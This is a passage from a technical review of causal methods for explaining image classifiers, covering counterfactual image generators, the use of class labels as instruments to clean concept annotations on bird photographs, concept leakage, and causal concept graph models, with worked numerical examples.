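Passing both tests is weak evidence that an estimate is free of confounding. A coin flip isn't correlated with anything, so the generator has nothing to change along with it. The class label has correlates, but a generator that wrongly changed them too would probably produce a larger effect and pass more easily. An estimate for "car" that includes the effect of roads could therefore pass both tests. Goyal and colleagues say that a pass does not show that the estimate is correct, while a failure suggests that it is substantially wrong. They report the tests only for the coloured digits, where both estimators were accurate, so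 we don't know whether the tests would have detected the errors on bars and bathrooms.

A stricter version of the second test would use a concept that, like colour in the 90/10 bars, has no effect itself but is correlated with something that does. An analyst rarely knows of such a concept in advance for natural photographs.

### When a perfect fit is not enough

A generator can match the data perfectly and still make the wrong edit. Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, prove that photographs and labels almost never determine what an edited version of a given photograph should look like. Even a complete causal graph doesn't settle it. One of their examples concerns age and grey hair in a collection of faces where 40% of old people and 20% of young people have grey hair. Three causal models fit these data equally well, and the percentages below follow from their equations:

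| What determines grey hair | Grey hair if everyone were old | Chance that ageing turns a young person's hair grey |
|---|---|---|
| Age, with separate chance factors for young and old | 40% | 40% |
| Age, plus a chance factor shared by young and old | 40% | 25% |
| A hidden factor that also determines who is old | 32% | 0% |

The first two models have the same causal graph, and the third has a different one. CaCE is an average over images, so it depends only on the first column of percentages. In this example, knowing the graph is enough to get that column right. Without the graph, even the average is uncertain. Editing an individual face correctly would require more than the graph, so Pan and Bareinboim aim for a weaker guarantee. The user names the labelled features that matter, and the generator must keep the probabilities of their changes within the range consistent with the data and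 the graph.

Strong correlations also make the edits harder to learn. *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (Reddy, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses images of digits whose colour matches the digit about 95% of the time. Its method trains a generator to translate between two sets of images, for example sevens that aren't red and sevens that are, then applies the learned recolouring to other digits. Two fixed networks check each edit, one penalising an unchanged colour and the other a changed digit. The method needs exceptions to the correlation, because if every seven were red, there would be no sevens of other colours to train on.

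Reddy and colleagues added the generated images to the training data of a digit classifier and tested it on images without the correlations. On digits with correlated foreground and background colours, accuracy was 43% without added images, 42% with images from a conditional variational autoencoder and 92% with their own method. On digits with correlated textures, the figures were 28%, 34% and 78%. This suggests that autoencoders like the one behind the CaCE estimates work poorly when correlations are this strong. The evidence is indirect because Reddy and colleagues measured the accuracy of a new classifier, not the error in an estimated effect, and also trained that classifier with an additional loss.

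### Newer image generators

More recent studies use better generators but still have difficulty isolating a concept. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, used StarGAN to explain a network that classifies CelebA faces as attractive or unattractive. For each concept, they took faces the network classified as unattractive and calculated the probability that changing the concept would reverse the decision. Adding arched eyebrows reversed it for only 3.4% of young women, while the TCAV score for arched eyebrows in women was 0.995.

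These two numbers could both be right, because a small rise in the score rarely reverses a decision. The results for removing arched eyebrows are harder to reconcile. According to TCAV, removing them would raise the score for about 1% of men, but the edits reversed the decision for 21% of young men, which requires a higher score in each case. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that correlated concepts may have distorted TCAV's results. The generator may also have changed more than the eyebrows. Adding stubble to young women, for example, changed the decision from unattractive to attractive for 14% of them, which looks more like a side effect of the editing than an effect of the stubble itself.

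Bjøru and colleagues concede that a generator trained on observed photographs may not isolate concepts. If "young" is the only label, the generator may learn to add grey hair whenever it makes a face older. If "grey hair" is also a label, the training penalises confusing the two. The generator can therefore separate a concept only from labelled correlates, and the same limit applies to class labels in CaCE and to perpendicular CAVs. For unlabelled correlates, Bjøru and colleagues relied on inspecting the images.

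Diffusion models, which now produce the most realistic images, can introduce an additional error. They generate an image by removing noise step by step. To edit a photograph, Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, first run this process backwards to recover the noise behind it. They then change an attribute, such as the patient's sex in an X-ray, and remove the noise again. The resulting change is often too weak, so researchers usually strengthen it with a technique called guidance. At each step the model predicts the noise ε both with the attribute values c and without them, and guidance multiplies the difference by a weight ω:

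ε = ε(without c) + ω × [ ε(with c) − ε(without c) ]

A weight above 1 strengthens every attribute in c, including those that should stay the same, so changing the patient's sex can also exaggerate the signs of a disease. Xia and colleagues call this attribute amplification and say guidance itself causes it, since it occurs even when the causal graph is known. They gave each group of attributes its own weight, which reduced unwanted changes in both natural and medical images. An analyst still has to list the attributes and decide which ones the intervention should affect.

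Restricting the edit to part of the image is another way to keep correlated features unchanged. *Pinpoint Counterfactuals* (2024) does this with automatic masks around the regions that show an attribute. In a model with known biases, these edits revealed biases closer to those found with real photographs than other editing methods did. However, real photographs contain the original correlations, so matching their results doesn't guarantee a correct causal effect. A mask also can't separate two features in the same region, such as a beard and the shape of the chin.

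Some image editors preserve correlations by design. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a generator with a built-in concept layer that lets users switch concepts on and off while "respecting feature correlations". This may make the edited image more plausible, but it is a drawback for CaCE if switching on one concept also changes another. According to *Causal-Adapter* (2025), editors that follow written instructions lack an explicit causal model of the attributes, so they can't guarantee that an edit has only the intended consequences.

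Confounders without a label may require human judgement. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) reports that some fast diffusion methods still change a person's apparent gender along with their hair colour. The paper's method edits each image along several directions, and a person decides for each direction whether the classifier should depend on it. This requires far fewer decisions than checking every edited image, but the person can recognise a confounder only if one of the directions makes it visible.

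## Using the class label as an instrument to clean concept labels

An image generator trained on wrong concept labels will make wrong edits. If annotators mark a bird's back as green whenever the water around it casts a green light, the generator learns to add green light when asked for a green back. Bahadori and Heckerman (ICLR 2021) try to correct the labels before training. They use an instrumental variable, a statistical tool for estimating a causal effect when the confounder is hidden and an experiment is impossible.

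### Instruments and two-stage regression

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether exercise lowers blood pressure. People who exercise more may also eat better, so comparing them with people who exercise less could mix the effects of exercise and diet. Now suppose a lottery gave some people free gym memberships. Winners exercise three hours a week on average and losers one hour, and their average blood pressures are 126 and 130. The draw was random, so winners and losers have similar diets on average. If winning affects blood pressure only through exercise, the two extra hours a week lowered it by 4 points, or 2 points per hour.

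The lottery is the instrument. *Dual Causal Inference* (2026), which uses instruments to answer questions about medical images, lists three conditions that a valid instrument must meet:

- Relevance: the instrument changes the cause. A lottery for a gym that nobody visited would be useless.
- Unconfoundedness: the instrument is independent of the confounder. The lottery would fail if people with better diets bought more tickets.
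- Exclusion: the instrument affects the outcome only through the cause. The lottery would fail if the gym also gave its members advice on diet.

Two-stage least squares applies the same idea to any number of values. The first regression predicts the cause from the instrument, and the second predicts the outcome from those predictions. Here the first regression predicts three hours of exercise for every winner and one hour for every loser, however much each person actually exercised. The predictions contain no information about diet, so diet can't distort the second regression.

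In symbols, let z be the instrument, p the cause, q the outcome and u the confounder, with z and u independent and of variance one:

```
p = αz + u
q = βp + γu
```

ordinary slope of q on p = β + γ / (α² + 1)

two-stage slope = Cov(z, q) / Cov(z, p) = αβ / α = β

We can test from the data whether z and p are correlated, but we need to know how the data arose to judge whether z is independent of an unrecorded confounder.

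### The species as an instrument

Bahadori and Heckerman treat the concept as the cause, the image as the outcome and the class label as the instrument. In their main example the classes are bird species. Let y be the species and x the photograph. As before, d is the real value of a concept such as "green back", c the annotator's record of it and u a hidden variable such as the light. Their causal graph corresponds to three equations:

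```
d = f1(y) + ε_d
c = d + h(u)
x = f2(u, d) + f3(y) + ε_x
```

The species determines the colour of the back, apart from individual variation ε_d. The photograph depends on the colour, on the light and, through f3, directly on the species, because species also differ in ways that the list of concepts leaves out. Bahadori and Heckerman assume that u and ε_d are independent of y.

The causal arrows run from label to concept to image, which suits birds better than some medical data. In Koh and colleagues' knee X-ray data, radiologists use concepts such as bone spurs to decide the arthritis grade. A shadow that someone misreads as a spur could also raise the grade, which would then no longer be independent of the shadow.

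Averaging the annotations over one species gives:

E[c | y] = f1(y) + E[h(u)] + E[ε_d]

The last two terms are the same for every species, so any difference between two species' averages comes from f1. The algorithm builds on this:

1. Predict each annotation from the label, d̂ = E[c | y]. For a label with categories, such as species, d̂ is just the average annotation in each category.
2. Train a network to predict d̂ from the image. The network outputs a probability distribution over concept values, to express its uncertainty.
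3. Train a second network to predict the label from concept values drawn from that distribution.
4. For each image, subtract every concept's overall average from its predicted value, and rank the concepts by the result.

Subtracting the overall average removes the constant terms. If the concept values follow a normal distribution and the label predictor is linear, steps 2 and 3 reduce to training the two halves of an ordinary bottleneck model separately, with d̂ in place of c. The correction therefore mainly replaces each annotation with its species' average.

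### When the averages are right

Suppose the true values of "green back" are 0.1 for species A and 0.7 for species B, and a reflection adds 0.3 to an annotation. Whether the averages are right depends on which photographs have reflections:

| Photographs with reflections | Average for A | Average for B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| A third of each species | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
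| Two thirds of A, none of B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| None of A, all of B | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

When reflections are equally common in both species, both averages rise by 0.1 and the difference between them stays correct. With equal numbers of photographs, step 4 subtracts 0.5 and leaves −0.3 and 0.3, the same result as with the true values. In the last two rows, the difference is wrong because the middle term of the equation is now E[h(u) | y], which changes with the species. More photographs would make the averages more precise but would not remove this error.

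Bahadori and Heckerman write that their definition of d places no restriction on u, since they attribute whatever the label does not predict to u and noise. This conflates two meanings of d. If d is the actual colour of the back, independence is a claim about the photographs, which is false in the third row. If d is the part of the annotation that the species predicts, the averages are correct by definition, but in the third row they include the reflections.

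They tested the method on synthetic data with known true concepts. They drew the label y and the confounder u as independent vectors of 100 random numbers and computed 100 concepts, their annotations and the image features with random matrices:

```
d = W1·y + noise
c = d + W2·u
x = W3·d + W4·u + noise
```

The error of a regular model trained on c persisted however much data it received. The debiased model's predictions were closer to the true concepts. In another version, Bahadori and Heckerman chose the matrices so that the label and the confounder acted on separate sets of directions, and the debiased predictions became perfect as the sample grew.

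With random matrices, some error remains because d and u can change the same image features. If a green back and green light look alike in a photograph, even a model trained on the true colours will sometimes confuse them, so this error doesn't come from the cleaned labels.

Both versions satisfy the method's assumptions by construction, because the confounder is independent of the label and the label does not directly enter the equation for x. The tests confirm that the correction works under these conditions, but not that bird photographs meet them.

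### Results on bird photographs

The bird data set, CUB, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Annotators recorded whether each of 312 concepts was present and how certain they were. Bahadori and Heckerman converted the answers to a scale from 0 (definitely absent) to 1 (definitely present), with 0.5 for parts the annotator couldn't see.

The photograph predicted 112 of the 312 annotations better than the species did. Its advantage was largest for colours of the back and upper tail, such as green, rufous and iridescent. Bahadori and Heckerman think the surroundings can easily confound colours.

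Hidden body parts could also explain much of this pattern. An annotator who can't see a bird's back records 0.5 for every back colour. Whether the back is visible depends on the bird's pose, which can be seen in the photograph but not inferred from the species. Bahadori and Heckerman singled out ten colour concepts and selected twelve photographs to illustrate the benefits of debiasing. In seven of those photographs, all ten concepts had a value of 0.5.

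The equation c = d + h(u) adds the same amount whatever the true value is, so it does not fit hidden parts. A hidden back replaces the true value with 0.5, which raises low values and lowers high ones. If the back is hidden in a fifth of each species' photographs, a species with a true value of 0 averages 0.1, and one with a true value of 1 averages 0.9. The difference between them shrinks from 1 to 0.8 even though hidden backs are equally common in both species. This does less harm than uneven reflections, because the order of the species stays the same.

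In the clearest example of a reflection, a photograph of a pelagic cormorant, the annotator gave "green back" and "green upper tail" the maximum value of 1.0. The species averages were 0.12 and 0.07, and the debiased model predicted 0.11 and 0.16. Bahadori and Heckerman attribute the annotation to reflections and the colour of the image. But the species' dark plumage has a greenish gloss, so the annotator may have recorded something real. The predictions' closeness to the species averages can't establish whether the annotation was wrong.

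In another photograph, of an ivory gull, the annotator had recorded 0.5 for "green back". The model predicted 0.08, close to the species average of 0.06. Ivory gulls are white, so the prediction describes the bird more accurately than the annotation does. But if the back is out of sight, the prediction is a worse record of the evidence in the photograph, since the model must have inferred the back's colour from something else.

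The main measurements compare the debiased model with a regular one trained on the individual annotations:

| Measure | Regular | Debiased |
|---|---|---|
| Correct species among the five best guesses | 39.5% | 49.3% |
| Rank correlation with species averages, all concepts | 0.406 | 0.508 |
| Rank correlation with species averages, ten colour concepts | 0.283 | 0.389 |

In *Improving explainable AI's explanations*, an Amazon Science post about the method, Bahadori describes the accuracy improvement as 25%. This is a relative increase. Accuracy rose from 39.5% to 49.3%, or about 10 percentage points.

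Both models are weak for this data set. The independently trained bottleneck model of Koh and colleagues named the correct species on its first guess 76% of the time, and *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports 70% for a standard bottleneck model on the official test photographs. The set-ups use different networks and concepts, but an improvement over such a weak baseline may not carry over to a stronger model.

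The rank correlations provide little evidence about whether the concepts are correct. Bahadori and Heckerman compared each model's predictions with the species averages, but they had also trained the debiased model on those averages. A model usually matches the labels it was trained on better than a model trained on different labels does. In the case where reflections affect two thirds of species A and none of species B, a model that predicts 0.3 and 0.7 would match the averages perfectly and still be wrong about the difference between the species.

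### Removing concepts and retraining

Bahadori and Heckerman also used the remove-and-retrain test (ROAR) to check the ranking from step 4. They set the lowest-ranked concepts of each image to zero, retrained the network that predicts species from concepts, and measured its accuracy again. They repeated this with between 10% and 95% of the concepts removed. If the ranking is good, the unimportant concepts are removed first, so accuracy should fall slowly.

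As concepts were removed, the debiased model kept a larger share of its initial accuracy than the other model did. Removing a few concepts improved both models, probably by eliminating noise, and accuracy was still decent with 95% of the concepts removed.

The result supports the ranking less than it seems to, because the choice of which concepts to remove can reveal the species. With 95% of concepts removed, about 16 of the 312 remain, and they differ from image to image. If "duck-like shape" and "spatulate bill" are among the 16, the retrained network can infer that the bird is a kind of duck just from those entries being nonzero. This applies to both models, but the debiased model should benefit more because it learned species averages, so its rankings are more typical of the species.

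The ranking also does not use the network that predicts the species. It measures only how far a concept's predicted value exceeds its average over all images. A concept can therefore rank first without affecting the predicted species, and a concept whose absence was decisive will rank near the bottom. To measure how much the predicted species depends on "green back", an analyst would have to change that concept's value and run the second network again.

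### Backgrounds that go with the species

Bahadori and Heckerman do not discuss the following objections, which come from working through their equations. The most serious is that the method assumes the confounder is independent of the label, but a bird's habitat depends on its species. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022) make a similar point in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, where they note that a vision system may fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

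Bahadori's illustration in the Amazon Science post has this problem. He describes birds with spatulate bills that photographers consistently photograph on water. A model could learn to associate water with the bill shape, and then misdescribe a starling near a lake. But the annotations in this example are already correct, so replacing them with species averages changes very little. The photographs still show water, and a network trained to predict the averages can still use the water to do so.

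Koh and colleagues came close to testing this case when they gave every species its own background, because all birds of a species also had the same concept labels. After the backgrounds were shuffled, the bottleneck models got about 7% of concept values wrong, compared with about 3% on the original photographs. Some of the increase could come from pasting the birds onto backgrounds, but the result suggests that labels shared by a whole species don't stop a model from using the background.

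The same experiment shows why the damage may be limited. Many species share a concept such as "black wings", so it occurs with many backgrounds in training. Koh and colleagues credit this for the advantage of bottleneck models over a standard network. A concept that only a few related species share, such as a spatulate bill, would be less protected.

Species averages and CaCE remove different kinds of confounding. The CaCE estimate compares images within each class, while averaging over a species keeps only the differences between classes. Averaging can therefore remove the effect of lighting that varies randomly between photographs, but not the effect of a habitat that differs between species.

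### The direct path from species to image

The species affects the image directly through f3(y), which breaks the exclusion condition. If the instrument also affects the outcome directly, so that q = βp + γu + δz, the two-stage slope becomes β + δ/α instead of β. In the lottery example, the estimated effect of exercise would include the benefits of the gym's dietary advice.

For the birds, suppose that changing "green back" from 0 to 1 raises an image feature by 1. Species B also has a crest, which isn't on the list of concepts and raises the same feature by 0.3. The feature is therefore 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 higher in species B. Dividing by the difference of 0.6 in "green back" gives an effect of 1.5, which is 50% more than the true effect. A network that predicts the concept from the image can make a similar mistake and treat the crest as a sign of a green back.

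This problem doesn't affect step 1, since the averages can be right even if the list of concepts is incomplete. Bahadori and Heckerman include the direct path because concept lists usually are incomplete. To send as much information as possible through the concepts, they train that path first and leave only the remaining information to the direct path. But if the crest and the green back always occur together, this procedure lets information about the crest pass through the green-back concept.

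The same procedure distorts the proposed measure of completeness, which is how much of the image's information about the label the concepts contain. After training the concept model, an analyst trains an unrestricted network on what that model failed to predict. If accuracy barely improves, the analyst concludes that the concepts are complete. But a prediction of "green back" that partly depends on the crest already contains some of the information the concepts lack, so the concepts look more complete than they are.

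The number of classes also limits the method. With two classes, such as malignant and benign, every concept has only two averages, so each cleaned concept is a rescaled copy of the diagnosis (or a constant). An explanation based on these concepts would only restate the diagnosis. The averages of 200 species can differ in 199 independent ways, which is still too few for a linear second stage to estimate separate effects for 312 concepts. The synthetic data had 100 label values for 100 concepts, which is exactly enough.

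### How the species gets into the concept labels

Replacing annotations with species averages gives all birds of one species the same 312 numbers. If no two species have identical numbers, the numbers identify the species. A network that learns to predict them is therefore learning to recognise species, whether or not it can detect individual attributes such as a green back.

This may account for much of the increase in accuracy from 39.5% to 49.3%. Another possible reason is that averages contain less noise, since each combines about 25 training annotations. Neither reason requires confounding. To test the first, an analyst could give each species the averages of a different, randomly chosen species. These labels would still identify the species but describe the wrong bird. If accuracy increased about as much as with the correct averages, the improvement would have little to do with better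 concepts. Bahadori and Heckerman don't report such a test.

Leakage occurs when concept values carry information about the label that doesn't belong to the concept. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* gives the example of a model that predicts "fur" and "tail" for cats and dogs. Both animals have both features, but the model can make "fur" slightly more likely for cats and "tail" slightly more likely for dogs. The label predictor can then tell the animals apart by comparing the two values.

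*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the label through mutual information, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another. Leakage is present if a predicted concept Ĉ reveals more about the label Y than the true concept C does:

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Averaging the annotations within each class increases the right-hand side. Suppose a dataset has equally many photographs of two species, and annotators mark a concept as present in 20% of the photographs of one species and 80% of those of the other. An individual annotation then carries 0.28 bits about the species. Replacing the annotations with their averages, 0.2 and 0.8, raises this to the full 1 bit, because the concept label then identifies the species with certainty.

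Treating the averages as the true concepts therefore makes this leakage undetectable. A predicted value can carry at most 1 bit about a choice between two species, so the inequality can never hold. The measure in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) has a similar limitation. It compares two classifiers, one that predicts the label from the true concepts and one that predicts it from the predicted concepts, and leakage is any advantage of the second over the first. If the true concepts are species averages, the second classifier could hardly do better than the first. Detecting the leakage requires a comparison with annotations of individual birds.

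*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) makes such a comparison and finds a related problem in bottleneck models. It tests which parts of the bird a model's concept values depend on, for instance by covering parts of the image. When all birds of a species share the same concept labels, the models use the head as a proxy for other body parts. Such a model might report a green back because it has recognised the bird's head. The paper does not test Bahadori and Heckerman's method, but their averages are also the same for all birds of a species.

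Leakage can be harmless if the only aim is to identify species. When the list of concepts is incomplete, the extra information improves accuracy. Both *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* and the audit accept that some leakage may be acceptable. Leakage is more of a problem when a reader wants to know why the model chose a species. An explanation such as "it's a cormorant because its back is black" is circular if the model inferred the black back after recognising a cormorant.

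### Averages and majority votes

Koh and colleagues applied a majority vote to the same data. The vote resembles Bahadori and Heckerman's averages but rounds them to 0 or 1. They introduced it because each annotation came from a single crowdworker rather than a bird expert, and because workers disagreed about similar concepts such as red and rufous bellies. They then kept only the attributes that the vote assigned to at least ten species, which left 112. It is a coincidence that photographs also predict 112 concepts better than species do.

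Averaging and majority voting respond differently to errors. If reflections lead annotators to mark a third of a species' black backs as green, the average is 0.33, but the vote is still correct. If they affect two thirds, the average is 0.67 and the vote labels the whole species green. Voting also discards some information about the species, but *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* notes that a list of zeros and ones shared by a whole species can still identify it.

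Both methods also erase real variation. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that birds of the same species can look different depending on sex and age. If half the birds in a species are red males and half are brown females, the average for "red" is 0.5, which describes neither sex, and the vote is wrong about half of the birds. In the equations of Bahadori and Heckerman, this variation is part of ε_d, and averaging removes it along with the errors. This is reasonable if the concept is meant to describe the species, but it loses information if the explanation should describe the bird in the photograph.

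Training the two halves of a bottleneck model separately doesn't solve the problem. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* describes one such procedure as free of leakage because errors in predicting the class label can't influence the concept units. But if every bird of a species has the same concept labels, the units still learn about the species from those labels.

### TCAV and later work

Bahadori and Heckerman suggest cleaning TCAV's concept labels in the same way, but they report no experiment. After this cleaning, a probe for "green back" would learn from labels that are the same for every photograph of a species. Its training data would not separate the colour from the species that have it, which is the perfect aliasing that Jayabahu describes. Moving a photograph's activations along the resulting direction could make them more typical of green-backed species in every respect. Such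 a species could therefore have a high TCAV score even if the network did not use back colour.

Nobody seems to have independently replicated the method or published a detailed criticism of it. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes it in one sentence as removing confounding information "to secure causality", but doesn't test it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), which tries to reduce leakage, also cites it. Neither the original results nor these citations show that the cleaned labels describe birds more accurately. A direct test would compare the predictions of the regular and debiased models with experts' annotations of individual birds, including some photographed outside their usual habitat.

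## Classifiers built around a causal graph of concepts

An ordinary bottleneck model cannot represent one concept causing another, even with perfect concept labels. *Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an insurance premium that depends on smoking and on health conditions. In an ordinary model, changing the "smoking" concept does not change the "health conditions" concept. The paper's model arranges the concepts and the label in a causal graph, so changing "smoking" can also change "health conditions".

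### One insurance premium, two models

Suppose an ordinary bottleneck model estimates two concepts from an applicant's medical scans and computes the premium from them (all the numbers are invented):

```
premium = 500 + 200 × smoker + 600 × condition
```

For one applicant the model estimates smoker = 1 and condition = 0.4, a 40% chance of heart disease. A graph model might use the same equation for the premium and add one for the condition:

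```
condition = 0.1 + 0.3 × smoker
```

| Values set by the analyst | Ordinary model | Graph model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 940 | 940 |
| smoker = 0 | 740 | 560 |
| condition = 0 | 700 | 700 |
| smoker = 0, condition = 0 | 500 | 500 |

In the ordinary model, setting smoker to 0 saves 200. In the graph model, it also lowers the chance of heart disease to 0.1, which saves another 600 × 0.3 = 180. Setting heart disease to 0 doesn't change smoking in either model, because effects do not alter their causes. It also cuts the path from smoking through heart disease, which Dominici and colleagues call blocking, so only smoking's direct effect of 200 remains.

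### How the model gets its graph

Causal concept graph models treat the label as one more variable in the graph. An encoder network turns the image into two vectors for each variable, one for its presence and one for its absence, and makes a first estimate of its value. A second network then predicts each variable from the others, using a matrix A of learnable arrow strengths. Training removes weak arrows and adds a penalty for cycles, where k is the number of variables, I the identity matrix, β a positive constant and A∘A the matrix of squared strengths:

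penalty = Tr[ (I + (β/k) A∘A)ᵏ ] − k

The matrix power adds up paths through the graph, and the trace Tr counts only those that return to their starting point. The penalty is therefore zero only if the graph has no cycles. After training, the model uses the image to compute the variables that have no incoming arrows, then computes their effects, and so on down to the label. After an intervention on a variable, it recomputes only the variables downstream of that one.

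The arrow strengths start from conditional entropies, which measure how uncertain one annotation remains when another is known. Dominici and colleagues chose this measure because it is asymmetric, but the asymmetry has little to do with causation. For any two variables:

H(X | Y) − H(Y | X) = H(X) − H(Y)

Suppose that half of 1,000 applicants smoke, and that 200 of the smokers and 50 of the non-smokers have the condition. The uncertainty that remains about each variable once the other is known is 0.91 bits for smoking and 0.72 bits for the condition. These differ only because smoking is closer to an even split. Training then adjusts the arrows, mainly to improve predictions, and smoking and the condition can each help predict the other.

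Dominici and colleagues also tried a version with a fixed graph, which the causal discovery algorithm GRaSP had found in the annotations. This was too slow for their data set with the most concepts.

### What the tests measured

Across all concepts and labels, the graph models with learned graphs were about as accurate as ordinary bottleneck models. On CelebA they scored 78.2%, compared with 79.0% for the bottleneck models. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, they scored 93.3%, compared with 92.2%.

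The causal graph classifiers showed their advantage when someone corrected mistakes in their concepts. Dominici and colleagues degraded the CelebA inputs and then replaced wrong concept values with true ones. Seven corrections raised the causal models' accuracy on the remaining variables by about 15 percentage points. The ordinary models needed corrections to all the concepts for a similar gain.

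However, corrections spread only downstream. In the invented data, if a doctor finds that an applicant has the heart condition, the chance that the applicant smokes rises from 50% to 80%. If the graph has an arrow from smoking to the condition, correcting the condition doesn't update the estimate for smoking. This is right for predicting what would happen if the condition were cured, but it ignores useful evidence if the aim is to correct the model's estimates.

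In the blocking test, the effect of one concept on the label fell to exactly zero in every graph model, while ordinary bottleneck models kept 98–100% of it. The zero follows from the design, because one variable can't affect another once every path between them is deleted. On CelebA, the model with a learned graph also had little effect to remove, averaging only 0.04 percentage points before blocking, compared with 5.6 in the ordinary model.

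The size of a concept's effect also depends on a training setting. Dominici and colleagues added a training term that rewards large causal concept effects. On dSprites, a set of images of simple shapes, this raised the average effect from 6.9 to 17.5 percentage points, while accuracy barely changed (99.6% and 99.4%). Each average can be correct for its own model without measuring how strongly the concepts are related in the world.

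### A graph of the classifier or of the world

The dSprites images followed known rules. A heart on the right was large, a heart at the top was red, and the label was positive for objects that were both large and red. GRaSP recovered these rules. The graph the model learned during training had the right rule for the label but made size a cause of shape. Setting the shape to "heart" in that model would leave the size unchanged, contrary to the rules, yet the model's accuracy was 99.4%.

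On CelebA, both versions predicted "male" from the absence of lipstick and heavy make-up. Removing these from a woman would therefore change the model's prediction to "male".

Dominici and colleagues do not consider it a defect that the graph's arrows can differ from real-world causation. They aim to show how a classifier reaches its decision, and a classifier may infer smoking from lung cancer even though smoking causes the cancer. They also accept that repeated training on the same data can produce different graphs. Their approach is reasonable for checking whether a classifier uses gender, for example. But an applicant who wants to know how much quitting smoking would save needs arrows that match real causes and effects.

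The graph can be incomplete even as a description of the classifier, because its arrows carry vectors computed from the image as well as concept values. When Dominici and colleagues removed 90% of the relevant concepts in a test on synthetic data, the graph model's accuracy stayed at about 85%, while an ordinary bottleneck model got worse. The missing information must have reached the label through those vectors, much like the leakage in models trained on species averages.

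### Equivalent graphs and hidden causes

As with age and grey hair, at least three causal models fit the data on the 1,000 applicants equally well. Smoking may cause the condition, the condition may lead people to smoke, or a hidden factor such as stress may cause both. The models disagree about the average effect of smoking on the premium:

| Relationship between smoking and the condition | Effect of smoking on the premium |
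|---|---|
| Smoking causes the condition | 380 |
| The condition causes smoking | 200 |
| A hidden factor causes both | 200 |

Observational data can sometimes reveal which way an arrow points. If two independent variables both correlate with a third, and there are no hidden causes, the arrows must point into the third. But in general, discovery algorithms can only narrow the graph down to a set of equivalent graphs.

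De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, use outside knowledge to choose among them. A discovery algorithm leaves an arrow undirected when the data don't settle its direction. A language model with access to retrieved documents then orients or deletes it, by majority vote over ten queries. To test this, De Felice and colleagues drew 10,000 cases from each of several published causal models and counted the errors in the recovered graph:

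| Benchmark | True arrows | Errors, data only | Errors with language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia (lung disease) | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Sachs (cell signalling) | 17 | 17 | 7 |
| Insurance | 52 | 19 | 18 |
| Alarm (patient monitoring) | 46 | 13 | 10 |
| Hailfinder (weather) | 66 | 22 | 22 |

The language model helped most on Sachs and not at all on Hailfinder. These graphs have been public for decades, so the model may have recalled some of them. De Felice and colleagues leave hidden confounders to future work.

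In another experiment, all odd digits were green in the training images, and all even digits were green in the test images. The discovery algorithm drew an arrow between colour and parity (odd or even), and the language model deleted it. This kept colour out of the classifier's last step, but the classifier still failed on the test images because its encoder had learned to read the digit from the colour. Its accuracy on parity reached about 90%, well above that of the other models, only after the researchers supplied the true digit.

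Researchers have also begun to learn concept graphs inside language models. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026) fits a linear causal model to 64 frequently active features, then compares removing 20 well-connected features with removing 20 random ones. This tests whether the graph identifies influential features, but not whether each arrow in the graph is correct.

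### Penalising unnecessary concepts

A model can also learn to ignore a correlated concept without a causal graph. In *Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models*, Dominici, Giannini and colleagues (2024) train a bottleneck model together with a generator that answers questions such as "what would have to change for this image to get the other label?" The training favours answers that change few concepts.

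They tested this on dSprites images, labelled positive if they contained at least one square or heart. The objects were green in 85% of the positive images and red or blue in 85% of the negative ones. In an ordinary bottleneck model, colour had a causal concept effect of 0.17, about the same as each shape. Joint training reduced it to 0.02 and raised the effects of the three shapes from 0.13–0.16 to 0.18–0.32.

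The ordinary model did use colour, so this method corrects the classifier rather than the explanation. It probably favoured shape because shape determined the label in every image, while colour matched the label in only 85%. If colour had also matched the label in every image, there would have been no such basis for favouring shape. Like perpendicular CAVs, the method can handle only correlated concepts that have been annotated.

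### Combining a known graph with the image

In the insurance example, the correct graph isn't enough to work out exactly what would happen if we set smoking to 0. The first estimate of the applicant's condition, 0.4, came from scans of a smoker, so it would be out of date. The graph's figure for non-smokers, 0.1, ignores everything else in the scans. An exact answer would require a model of how the scans would change.

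Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, approximate it by multiplying the two distributions, with a weight α between 0 and 1:

P(concepts) ∝ P(from the image)¹⁻ᵅ × P(from the graph)ᵅ

With α = 0.5, the applicant's chance of heart disease becomes 0.21 and the premium about 628. With α = 0.9, the chance is 0.12, close to the graph's value.

Chen and Zhao's model and its competitors performed similarly on ordinary test images. In an addition task, turning the test images upside down reduced accuracy on the individual digits from over 92% to below 20%. After one correction, Chen and Zhao's model led the next best by 23 percentage points on the sums. Reversing a correlation between digits and colours misled every model before any correction, but Chen and Zhao's model again did best after correction.

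Chen and Zhao assume that the graph is known, that it has no hidden confounders and that the concepts contain everything in the image that matters for the label. They generated the digit pairs from a graph they chose, so the first two assumptions held for that data, but an insurer would have to justify all three.

*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) uses interventional mediation analysis, a statistical method for dividing an effect among several intermediate variables, so it does not need to order the concepts causally.

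### Explaining a black box through a copy

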